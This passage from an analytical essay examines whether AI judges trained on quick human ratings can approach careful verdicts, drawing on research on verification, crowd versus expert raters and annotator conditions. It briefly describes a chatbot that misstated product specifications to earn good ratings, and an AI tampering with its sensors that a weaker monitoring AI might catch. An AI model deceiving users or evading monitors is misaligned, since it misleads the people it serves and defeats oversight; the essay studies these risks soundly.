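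More ratings help when raters err independently and are right more often than not. They can hurt when the student's advantage comes from failing to copy its teacher, since every additional label makes copying easier. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on a teacher's labels should produce perfect imitation and no gain. Oh and colleagues found that a student trained for too long first corrected the labels, then lost most of that benefit as it came to fit them completely. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student too long, and adds that the teacher must generalize well and be well calibrated.

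Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out how many labels are too many in a simple setting. Teacher and student are the same kind of linear model, and both train until they fit their data exactly. The student can beat the teacher without any advantage in size, knowledge or early stopping, because a limited number of labels lets it reproduce only part of what the teacher learned, and that part may contain more of the signal than of the error. This typically works only within a middle range of label counts, because a student with too few labels learns too little and one with too many also learns the teacher's errors. They also found conditions in which extra labels did no harm to a large enough student with more features than the teacher.

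These thresholds come from linear regression, and it would be rash to assume they hold for reward models. But they weaken the simplest version of the second position, that more quick ratings steadily bring the judge closer to the deliberate verdict. A developer might do better to have several people rate each pair in a smaller set, which would reduce the noise while giving the judge fewer examples of the bias.

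### What human errors would have to be like

Whether these theorems apply to human ratings depends on why the raters go wrong.

| Why raters choose wrongly | What would let a judge do better |
|---|---|
| Slips, such as a misclick | Enough ratings of similar pairs |
| They can't tell, so they guess | Other pairs in which the feature they missed goes along with one they noticed |
| Length, tone or formatting misleads them | Correct ratings of answers with the same content in a different style, and a judge that compares content |
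| They share a false belief | Knowledge from pretraining that outweighs the ratings |

The first two kinds fit the theory well. The third, which includes surface quality, could go either way. The misfit theorem can remove a bias toward length only if the judge can't express length in its scores, and any language model can. In a test by Burns and colleagues, student models quickly learned the mistake when the longest questions were the ones labeled wrong. The account by Lang and colleagues is more hopeful, but it requires raters to get most cases right within each group that the theory treats together, and the cases they rate correctly must lie close to the ones they get wrong.

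Shared false beliefs are the hardest case. If most raters think that people use only 10% of their brains, they will prefer an answer that repeats the myth, and every paraphrase of that answer will be mislabeled too. A pretrained model was probably trained on both the myth and its debunking, so it may well have learned that the claim is false. But the ratings on this topic favor the myth, so to reject it, the judge would have to carry over a concept of truth from subjects that the raters understood.

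Developers could find out which kinds of error dominate by collecting careful verdicts on a sample of pairs, then training a small model to predict the quick raters' errors from length, tone and formatting alone. If the small model succeeds, a large judge can learn the same errors, and the misfit theorem offers little protection against them. If it fails, the second position becomes more plausible, though the errors may still be predictable from something subtler.

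## The case that the gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals is closing

People who hold the third position expect developers to improve or replace the training signal, so that the limits of quick ratings matter less over time. Their view doesn't depend on AI judges avoiding their raters' mistakes. It relies on four premises: checking work is often easier than producing it, people can break hard judgments into checks, skill learned on checkable work carries over to other work, and AI help makes each minute of human judgment more useful. The main difficulty is that the gap could widen even if all four are true, because work on measurable goals may be speeding up even faster.

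### Checking is often easier than producing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei describes tasks that are much faster to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Engineers might need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

Easy checks are useful because a system can make many attempts and keep the ones that pass. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the check makes no mistakes. Then 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including a correct answer, and the check will find it. But if the check lets through 1% of wrong answers, about half the answers that pass will be wrong. If it lets through 10% of wrong answers, about 91% of the answers that pass will be wrong.

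Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check one in seconds, they can check many at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. Quick ratings meet the speed condition, but they track quality badly in the trap pairs from the earlier example.

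As evidence, Wei says that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular ones are a biased sample. His better example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that guesses solutions to a problem and checks them automatically. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven smaller ones. One good answer to such an unsolved problem is valuable even if the system has learned nothing it can use elsewhere.

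Some work is no easier to check than to do. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people would take years. Even in the Instagram example, a layperson can see that the photos load but not whether the site leaks passwords.

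Checking is also harder when something pushes bad solutions past the checker, as training against a flawed judge does, because the checker then has to consider every way a solution could fail. One reply is that the checker doesn't have to settle every case. No general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, but someone who wants a program that stops can reject any doubtful one and ask for another. This works only if the policy can find good solutions that are also easy to check.

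Puzzles can't show how often ordinary work is easier to check than to produce. Researchers would need to time experts producing and checking the same legal advice, research or software. They would also need to plant errors to see how many the checkers miss.

### Breaking a judgment into checks

People can often make work easier to check by preparing first. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Preparation doesn't always make checking trivial. A list of famous Dutch soccer players would help someone check answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a name that isn't on the list would still take some work to check.

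In AI training, an expert's preparation can take little time per answer because developers reuse it many times. If an expert spends ten hours writing a checklist for one difficult medical question, and the policy answers that question 1,000 times during training, the checklist takes 36 seconds of expert time per answer, no more than many quick ratings. Developers rely on this saving when they use rubrics, which are written criteria that an AI judge applies.

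In a comment on Christiano's essay, Jan Kulveit suggested that human values might be a complex combination of easily measured goals and models of the world. If so, a proxy with enough measurable parts could represent what people care about. He wasn't sure this was true, and said the proxy might still stop representing human values as systems became more powerful.

One obstacle, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), is that a person who recognizes good work may be unable to turn that judgment into a measure, because the criteria are tacit and depend on context. A checklist for the medical question might cover doses and drug interactions, but not whether the answer would frighten a patient into stopping treatment. Training would then reward answers that met every item on the checklist and still did harm.

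To test this premise, one group of experts could write the criteria, and a second group could carefully judge answers without seeing those criteria. The most informative answers to judge would come from a model trained to meet the criteria, because they would score well whether or not they were good.

### Carrying skill over

A model that learns to check each step of a proof may also become better at finding the weak step in a legal argument. If so, training with verifiable rewards in mathematics could improve AI judges in law and other fields that lack automatic checks.

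Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a reason to expect less skill to carry over from verifiable tasks to others. He calls verifiability the most predictive feature to look at in AI, because a system can practice a verifiable task. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says practice requires an environment that allows fresh starts, many attempts and some kind of reward. If skill carried over completely, models would improve about as fast at everything else, so verifiability would predict very little. Wei also expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. But neither measures how much skill carries over, and progress could be uneven even with a good deal of transfer.

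The obvious experiment is to train one copy of a model only on automatically checked tasks and leave another unchanged. Experts with ample time would then compare the two copies' work on tasks that have no automatic check. Quick ratings wouldn't be enough, because the trained copy might only have learned to sound more rigorous.

### AI help for the people who judge

Several people stated a version of the fourth premise in the comments on Christiano's essay. Rohin Shah somewhat expected the essay's first problem to be solved by default. He thought the essay assumed that human reasoning would get no more powerful, whereas people could use AI to improve it. Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse things like click-maximization on Facebook. But if they had already lost the power to reverse such things,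 he expected them to lose nearly all control over the future.

Christiano thought that a weaker AI could help catch a stronger one tampering with its sensors. Most plausible ways of tampering would pass through intermediate stages that show hints of it, and the weaker AI could recognize those hints. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late.

A commenter, SoerenMind, doubted Shulman's argument because somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment. SoerenMind argued that the plan would most plausibly work if the systems produced solutions that people could check, but that supervising them would then have been relatively easy anyway. This is a good objection, and it makes the fourth premise depend partly on the first. AI help is most valuable when it breaks a claim that people can't check into smaller claims that they can.

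The relevant test is whether raters with AI help come closer to the deliberate verdict than unaided raters given the same amount of time. It has to include cases where the AI is wrong, because otherwise raters could do well just by agreeing with it.

### Two meanings of "closing"

A closing gap could mean that people and AI systems are getting better at hard-to-measure work, or that this work is catching up with measurable work. The four premises mostly support the first meaning, but Christiano's claim is about the second. He claims that machine learning speeds up the pursuit of measurable goals more than the pursuit of other goals.

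Tobias Baumann asked Christiano why powerful AI should make this problem worse, since organizations already optimize for what is easy to measure. Christiano again pointed out that machine learning relies on trying many things and keeping what works. He agreed that AI need not be better at easily measured goals than at others, but thought that overcoming this advantage would, in some real sense, require "solving alignment".

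A hypothetical example shows how the two senses differ. A company writes 100 answers to customers each day, and its experts carefully review them all. AI then makes writing, which is easy to measure, ten times as fast, and careful review, which is hard to measure, twice as fast.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Answers carefully reviewed per day | 100 | 200 |
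| Answers written for each one reviewed | 1 | 5 |
| Share reviewed | 100% | 20% |

The experts are twice as productive, so the company has improved at both kinds of work. But the ratio of answers produced to answers reviewed has risen from 1 to 5, and 800 answers a day now go out without review. To restore the old ratio, AI would have to make review ten times as fast as it originally was, too.

Training on checkable work can't close the gap alone unless it improves hard-to-measure work just as much. Breaking judgments into checks is more promising because it can make some of that work measurable. If automatic checks could reliably settle 800 of 1,000 answers, experts could review the other 200.

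Absolute progress is enough to bring a judge closer to the deliberate verdict on a given type of task. Christiano's worry about society depends more on relative progress, because the ratio affects how much is done without anyone being able to tell whether it is good.

### The cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues build an economic model of the relative claim. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify:

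cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn the truth about a result, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of verification because an expert can often predict the outcome. But experienced people also charge more. If one expert has twice the experience of another and three times the wage, verification by the first costs 50% more.

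The paper defines the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share whose results people can afford to verify. Suppose AI can do 40% of tasks more cheaply, and people can afford to verify half of those tasks and half of the rest. The gap is then −10 percentage points, but 20% of all tasks are ones that AI can do more cheaply and people can't afford to verify. If AI improves to 80% of tasks and people can still afford to verify half of each group, the gap rises to +30 points and the share they can't afford to verify rises to 40% of all tasks that AI and people could do.

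Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because computing power can keep growing while human time can't. They also think that automating routine work will deprive junior staff of the practice they need to become expert verifiers, and that experts' corrections will become training data for automating their own work. Companies may still deploy AI for work that nobody can feasibly check, because other people bear part of the harm when it fails.

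This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurement. It is also partly a matter of definition, because the paper counts a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as with a unit test. The human part of verification is therefore always whatever nobody has managed to automate. Better tests can shrink that part but can't make it easy. The model also allows for the third position: tools that make AI behavior easier to observe would shorten feedback time, and simulated practice could give people experience they no longer get at work. If such tools cut feedback time to a tenth, verification would cost a tenth as much. Researchers could test the prediction by tracking the price of doing a fixed set of tasks, and of checking them to a fixed standard, over several years.

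AI judges are the obvious way to make checking cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a judge may share blind spots with the system it checks. Suppose a system gets 100 of its 1,000 answers wrong. A judge that misses 10% of errors lets 10 wrong answers through, while one that shares the system's blind spots might miss 80% and let 80 through. The two judges could cost the same, and a company that counted only the number of answers checked would see no difference between them. The paper assumes that this effect is large, though its size presumably depends on how similar the judge is to the system it checks.

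*Can we safely automate alignment research* gives an economic reason to be more hopeful. When difficulty in evaluating work holds back valuable automation, people will probably put a lot of effort into solving that problem. But the essay warns that mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in alignment research, that progress in those fields may come too late to help, and that some alignment research may be especially hard to evaluate.

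### Objections to the relative claim

A critic on LessWrong raised three objections to Christiano's argument, without claiming that any was decisive. One, based on historical precedent, was that people often apply a new tool too widely but notice where it fails and stop. The critic's example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex method, an efficient way to solve a large class of optimization problems, and later used it to plan his diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he ruled out vinegar, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for a common-sense diet.

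One reply was that Christiano's scenario applies only when AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, and there isn't much precedent for that. Another was that Dantzig could ignore his computer's advice, while newer systems act with some autonomy and make subtler mistakes. The second reply seems stronger because Dantzig's example depends on people noticing the failure, and anyone can reject 500 gallons of vinegar without careful thought.

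The critic also argued that a gradual failure should have shown early signs, and saw none by the end of the 2010s. Those who replied pointed to biased classifiers, whose fairness is hard to measure, and to social media algorithms that maximize clicks. One quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who blamed such algorithms for making users more extreme and so more predictable. The same person also reported Yann LeCun's claim that Facebook had since changed its approach. Zvi Mowshowitz commented on Christiano's essay that the problem was already quite bad before machine learning and had since become much worse. But the problem's existence before machine learning can't by itself show that machine learning widens the gap.

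The last objection was that measurability is only one of several ways in which progress could be uneven. For instance, machine learning also favors tasks with a lot of data. A country's economic output is easy to measure, but annual figures provide at most a few hundred data points. One person replied that deep learning would probably overcome its other limitations, and that getting it to do what people mean rather than what they measure seemed the problem most likely to remain unsolved. The same person found the data example somewhat convincing, but expected learning from unlabeled data to make this limitation less important. Language models pretrained on ordinary text have since reduced the need for labeled examples in many tasks, which supports that expectation.

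## Do people change their verdicts when they evaluate for longer?

The dispute matters only if quick ratings differ systematically from deliberate verdicts, because averaging already removes noise. So the direction of people's changes after a longer look matters as well as the number. Suppose raters reconsider 1,000 pairs in which one answer sounds more confident than the other, and they reverse 200 of their choices. If 100 switch to the confident answer and 100 switch away from it, the quick ratings were noisy but not biased toward confidence. If 180 of the 200 switch away from it, the quick raters shared a bias toward confidence. Some reversals would happen even if raters took a second quick look, so a good study would measure those too.

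The reason people change their verdicts also matters. An AI judge that reads only the answer could in principle match a person who thinks for longer, or an expert. But if people change their verdicts because they later find out what happened, the judge would have to predict the outcome.

### The same people with more time

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) asked the same people for a fast, a medium and a slow judgment on each question. They wanted to know whether a model trained on many fast judgments and a few slow ones could predict slow judgments. This would be useful because a single slow judgment could take five hours of research, according to the project's web page, Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

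In one task, participants answered estimation questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to change it, and then another 180. In the other task, they judged whether a politician's or journalist's claim was true. They could search the web for this task, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The team collected 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 estimation questions, and 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 political claims. The participants were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities.

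Slow judgments were significantly more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had expected. The team plotted the spread of people's errors but didn't report an average for each stage. The average for slow judgments can be found from one of the baselines, which predicts that everyone will give the true answer with full confidence. Its error is therefore the mean squared distance between the slow judgments and the truth, which was 0.216 for estimation and 0.242 for political claims. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and lower is better, so even the slow judgments were not very good. Overconfidence probably explains part of this, since giving 90% to a false claim scores 0.81.

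Fast answers were often 50%, and people became more confident in one direction or the other as they took longer. Answers that were confident from the start were less likely to change. Extra time therefore seems mostly to have turned "I don't know" into an answer, and less often to have corrected a confident mistake. Some questions misled most people, but Evans and colleagues say that participants' answers rarely ran against the truth. This suggests little shared bias, though it may not apply to ratings of AI answers, because fluent prose or a confident tone can mislead raters in a way that a question about the weight of a whale can't.

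Evans and colleagues said their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. They thought the tasks rewarded extra work too little, and recommended tasks in which each additional bit of research improves the answer slightly. The median participant answered only five questions, so it was hard to tell differences in skill from noise. A probability for a yes-or-no question also conveys little about what someone thinks. People could stop early, so some "slow" judgments took 30 seconds or less. They also revised their own earlier answers instead of starting afresh, which may have discouraged them from changing their minds.

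The team had planned a third task, closer to rating AI answers, in which researchers would judge how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few people volunteered. The answers from the other two tasks are in a public code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, so anyone could calculate the missing averages.

Psychologists have tested the effect of time in other ways, with mixed results. In *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge headlines under time pressure while remembering a visual pattern, then judge them again without these constraints. With time to think, people believed false headlines less, but their belief in true ones did not fall in the same way. The first position predicts this kind of one-directional change.

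Telling people to think slowly seems to help little. *Comparing Fast Thinking and Slow Thinking* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) used standard problems in which intuition tends to mislead. Making people hurry clearly did harm, but telling them to slow down had at best a small benefit over giving no instructions, and the evidence for that benefit was equivocal. Deliberation can also make judgments worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), students who analyzed why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than students who just tasted and scored them. Developers might therefore gain more by removing severe time pressure than by asking raters to reflect, especially if the raters don't know enough to reflect usefully.

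### When raters find out what happened

New information can change verdicts much more. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see whether the products met it. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

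Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings. The other half used one trained on ratings made after a simulated outcome. (A larger AI model supplied both sets of training ratings, but the ratings below come from people.)

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
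| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost equal immediate ratings, although one was much worse. Among users of the worse chatbot, initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how well their purchases served them. In one example from the paper, a model trained on immediate ratings described two products as having 8K resolution when neither did.

In this experiment the same people changed their verdicts, and the average moved sharply in one direction for the worse chatbot and hardly at all for the other. But quality depended on a hidden fact that the shoppers could not have discovered by thinking longer. The experiment shows that quick ratings can miss a large difference, but it doesn't measure how often they do so in ordinary use. An AI judge could catch the lie if it also saw the product specifications, but not if it read only the conversation,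 as the shoppers did.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, studied expert raters in a case where nobody had hidden anything. They started with 43 research ideas about prompting language models, 19 from human researchers and 24 from an AI system. Expert reviewers had already scored the written proposals. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, which took 103 hours on average. Then 58 experts reviewed the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from, spending a little under an hour on each review.

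| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

On all four measures, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, and their scores fell significantly more afterward. The AI ideas ended up behind, though Si and colleagues caution that the final difference was not significant when they counted each idea once. The early reviewers therefore seem to have shared a bias in favor of the AI ideas. In most cases, an idea's early score also only weakly predicted its later one.

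Most of the change probably came from new information. Reviewers of the proposals often had to assume that a method would work, and one called the outcome "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing. The fall in novelty ratings is harder to explain, since an idea doesn't become less original when it fails. Perhaps disappointing results led reviewers to rate everything lower.

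The people who carried out the ideas also changed some details of the experiments. In six AI projects, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects didn't alter the conclusions. A more serious limitation for this question is that different experts, with different information, reviewed the proposals and the finished projects, so the study can't show individuals changing their minds.

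### Confident answers and careful checks

Usually no later outcome shows whether an ordinary rating of an AI answer was right, so the nearest substitute is a careful check of the same text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones. Crowd workers (people recruited online for short paid tasks) marked the errors they found, and the three researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves. The figures below show the share of answers that each group marked as having an error, excluding those where the model refused the request.

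| Tone of the answer | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents the request, crowd | Misrepresents the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowd missed errors in every tone. More importantly, assertive answers were the most accurate by the crowd's count but the least accurate by the researchers' count. Averaging more crowd ratings would only have increased confidence in the wrong order.

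Few of the workers were clicking at random. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, they marked down replies to the wrong question more than 97% of the time, though such replies are easy to spot. Their instructions included looking up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They also agreed fairly well with one another about factual errors, but agreement between quick raters doesn't show that they are right.

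The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each tone, knew what they were testing, and concede that their labels were not strictly unbiased. They also took more care and probably had more expertise, so the study can't separate the effects of care and expertise. Another result suggests that procedure matters even without expertise. Crowd workers who first looked for a list of specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of workers who rated only overall quality.

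Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion less directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained smaller models on ChatGPT's outputs, and about 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's own. The workers rated roughly 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training models to imitate ChatGPT broadly brought little or no improvement on standard tests of knowledge and coding. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine learning method in the same tidy list format as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong.

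Gudibande and colleagues attribute the high ratings to workers who lacked the expertise or the time to notice such errors. That is plausible, but the benchmarks used different questions from those the workers rated, and the paper doesn't report a careful second rating of the 255 comparisons. Some of those answers may have been as good as ChatGPT's. When the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, its ratings showed the same trends as the workers', so an AI judge of that period did not expose the problem either.

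### Rechecking public votes

Public arenas are websites where visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and vote for one. They have collected far more human verdicts than any of these experiments, but hardly any of those verdicts get a careful second opinion. In one exception, *Search Arena* (2025), three experts rechecked 100 of more than 12,000 votes. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The check was meant to show that users weren't voting at random. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the disputed votes favored a particular kind of answer, and with so few votes rechecked, the true rate could easily be nine points higher or lower.

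Fact-checkers for *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations with AI systems. Only 12 responses made factual claims, but nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases the user had chosen the option with the most mistakes. Most of the conversations were about things like recipes, travel or feelings, and checking facts would presumably have changed few of those verdicts. More time wouldn't always help with factual questions either. One user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered the accurate replies propaganda.

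Arena, which runs a public leaderboard, acknowledges that people's votes may not always reflect factual accuracy because checking claims by hand is slow. It has begun using AI search agents to audit a random sample of comparisons, and offers an optional ranking that combines the audit with the votes. Surge AI criticizes the votes much more harshly, calling them "garbage inputs" from volunteers with no reason to be careful, but it sells human annotation and so has a commercial interest in the claim.

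Some hasty votes are easy to detect. *RSI Arena* (2026) counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. This and other filters removed nearly a quarter of the votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685. Comparing the hasty votes with the rest would be an easy way to find out whether hasty voters lean toward longer or more confident answers.

Collecting more votes wouldn't settle whether style misleads voters or is a real sign of quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes about 137,000 votes from a French arena to see which features of presentation are associated with winning. It notes that an earlier project adjusted another arena's rankings for length and formatting, which changed the order of the models, but couldn't determine which explanation was right. To find out, researchers need a verdict from people who have checked the content.

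### Experts and crowds

In several datasets, experts and ordinary raters judged the same items. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, used 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each rated by two crowd workers and two screened experts. In 2,885 of them, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those cases.

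Noise could produce this apparent difference between experts and crowds. Ignoring ties, if all four raters independently picked the better answer 82% of the time, the two sides would still choose opposite winners in about 9% of the cases where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters did too. The two experts disagreed on half of all the comparisons, so the ratings were noisy. Switching from crowd to expert ratings changed each model's win rate by less than three percentage points and left the ranking of the six models unchanged. Jha estimates that a ranking of ten models would have an 86% chance of at least one change.

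There is one hint of a consistent difference between the crowd and the experts. Jha had three AI judges rate a sample of the same comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by about four to seven percentage points. One judge showed no clear effect in an earlier run with half as many comparisons. Jha hypothesizes that the judges learned this preference from crowd ratings used in their training, but has no data on how they were trained.

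The difference between experts and crowds looks more one-sided in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), which studied replies to people describing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations that experts had judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. Experts never disagreed with each other in this way. This suggests that some crowd workers mistook the appearance of sympathy for real sympathy. However, the comparison covers only conversations that experts had judged dismissive, so it could show crowd workers being too generous but not too harsh.

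Expertise may matter less than attention in some work. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts, attentive non-experts and crowd workers sorted texts into categories by written rules. Crowd workers agreed with others substantially less, while the attentive non-experts behaved much like the experts. On texts where AI models disagreed, agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60%, and agreement among the non-experts fell similarly. Sorting texts by a rule is a narrower task than judging an AI answer, but the result is a reason not to assume that an expert label settles a difficult case.

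Experts also revise their own verdicts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts looked again at parts of AI-written research reports where their ratings differed from a model's, and could only keep their answer or switch to the model's. They switched more often when the topic was near their specialty than when it was squarely within it. Some may have learned from the model's explanation, while others may have just trusted the model.

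In some fields, experts may never agree on a verdict, however carefully they evaluate. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts disagreed about the safety of AI responses because they held different clinical philosophies. More time might make each expert surer of their own view. An AI judge could predict what experts of each philosophy would say, but there would be no common answer for it to find.

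### The missing comparison

None of these studies had the same people rate a large set of AI answers quickly and then slowly. Evans and colleagues used the same people but asked about whales and political claims. Liang and colleagues also used the same people but gave them new facts. The studies of confident answers compared different groups, who varied in care, expertise and sometimes what they knew about the experiment.

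A better dataset would contain pairs of ordinary AI answers, including some in which the worse answer looks better. Each rater would judge a pair quickly, then judge it again weeks later, when they had probably forgotten their first choice. The second judgment would be randomly assigned to be quick, slow without outside help, or slow with access to sources. The pairs judged quickly twice would show how often people change their verdicts without extra time or sources. Comparing them with the slow, unaided judgments would show the effect of time, and comparing the two slow groups would show the added effect of sources. Experts could judge a smaller sample in the same way.

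Collecting 5,000 slow judgments at an hour each would take 5,000 hours. That is considerable but feasible, since the researchers who carried out 43 ideas for Si and colleagues spent about 4,400 hours.

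## How much time commercial annotators get, and what they are paid for

In the study that followed 43 research ideas to completion, reviewers spent nearly an hour on each finished project. People who rate AI answers for a living have often had only minutes, and under some pay schemes they earn less per hour if they take longer. Their pay is better documented than the time they spend, so the evidence on time comes from a handful of cases.

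### Minutes per answer

*Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, Bloomberg, 2023) draws on interviews with people who rated answers from Google's chatbot and on documents that set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The raters worked for companies such as Appen and Accenture, and some earned as little as $14 an hour. They assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without expertise in them.

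In its guidelines, Google asked raters to consider qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence. Raters also had to look out for misleading information, using what they already knew or a quick web search, but Google added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which Google called a minor mistake. It probably was minor for that question, but another example concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, where a small factual error could matter a great deal.

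Google denied a claim by Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, that an automated system flagged raters for taking their time. Google also said that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation, that the ratings didn't directly affect the model's outputs, and that it had other ways to improve accuracy. If so, Google was deliberately collecting judgments of surface quality, and the risk depends on what it combined them with. Three minutes was the shortest deadline that Alba reported.

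OpenAI's labelers had a running clock on their screens. A screenshot from Ouyang and colleagues shows it at 5 minutes 39 seconds on the third page of eleven, though a single reading is weak evidence of typical speed. The labelers scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. Each ranking compares many pairs of answers, so the time per comparison is shorter than the time on the clock. If a labeler spent 18 minutes on nine answers, the 36 comparisons in the ranking would average 30 seconds each.

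More time wouldn't have removed every difference between these ratings and a deliberate verdict. While labelers produced the training data, OpenAI asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A labeler who followed the training instructions could therefore have noticed a factual error, thought about it for an hour, and still preferred the answer that contained it.

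Anthropic drew on about 30 regular workers for its early assistant. About half came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and the rest from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the MTurk workers earned a fee per task and usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a week, or roughly four to six times as many per person as the Upwork workers. This was partly because they chose to take on more work, but Anthropic acknowledged that their pay structure also "incentivized quicker conversations". It raised the fee for tasks that took longer and tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage.

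### From crowd workers to lawyers

Early RLHF projects mostly hired generalists. Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey, 37% had a master's degree and none had a doctorate. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which released an open dataset for training reward models, estimated that its crowd workers earned an average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times the local average. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), another open dataset, Scale AI set annotators' pay based on the project, the skills it required and local living costs.

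By 2025, platforms were also recruiting professionals in large numbers. Bloomberg Government's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing hired bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, in some cases for hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. These contractors grade work such as financial memos and legal briefs against detailed rubrics. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

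Companies still employ generalists. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reported that GlobalLogic employed about 1,400 raters under a contract with Google and paid generalists from $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had a master's or doctorate, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work. So even among highly educated raters, pay in these reports ranges from about $20 to $400 an hour. We can't tell from headcounts and wages what share of ratings now comes from experts.

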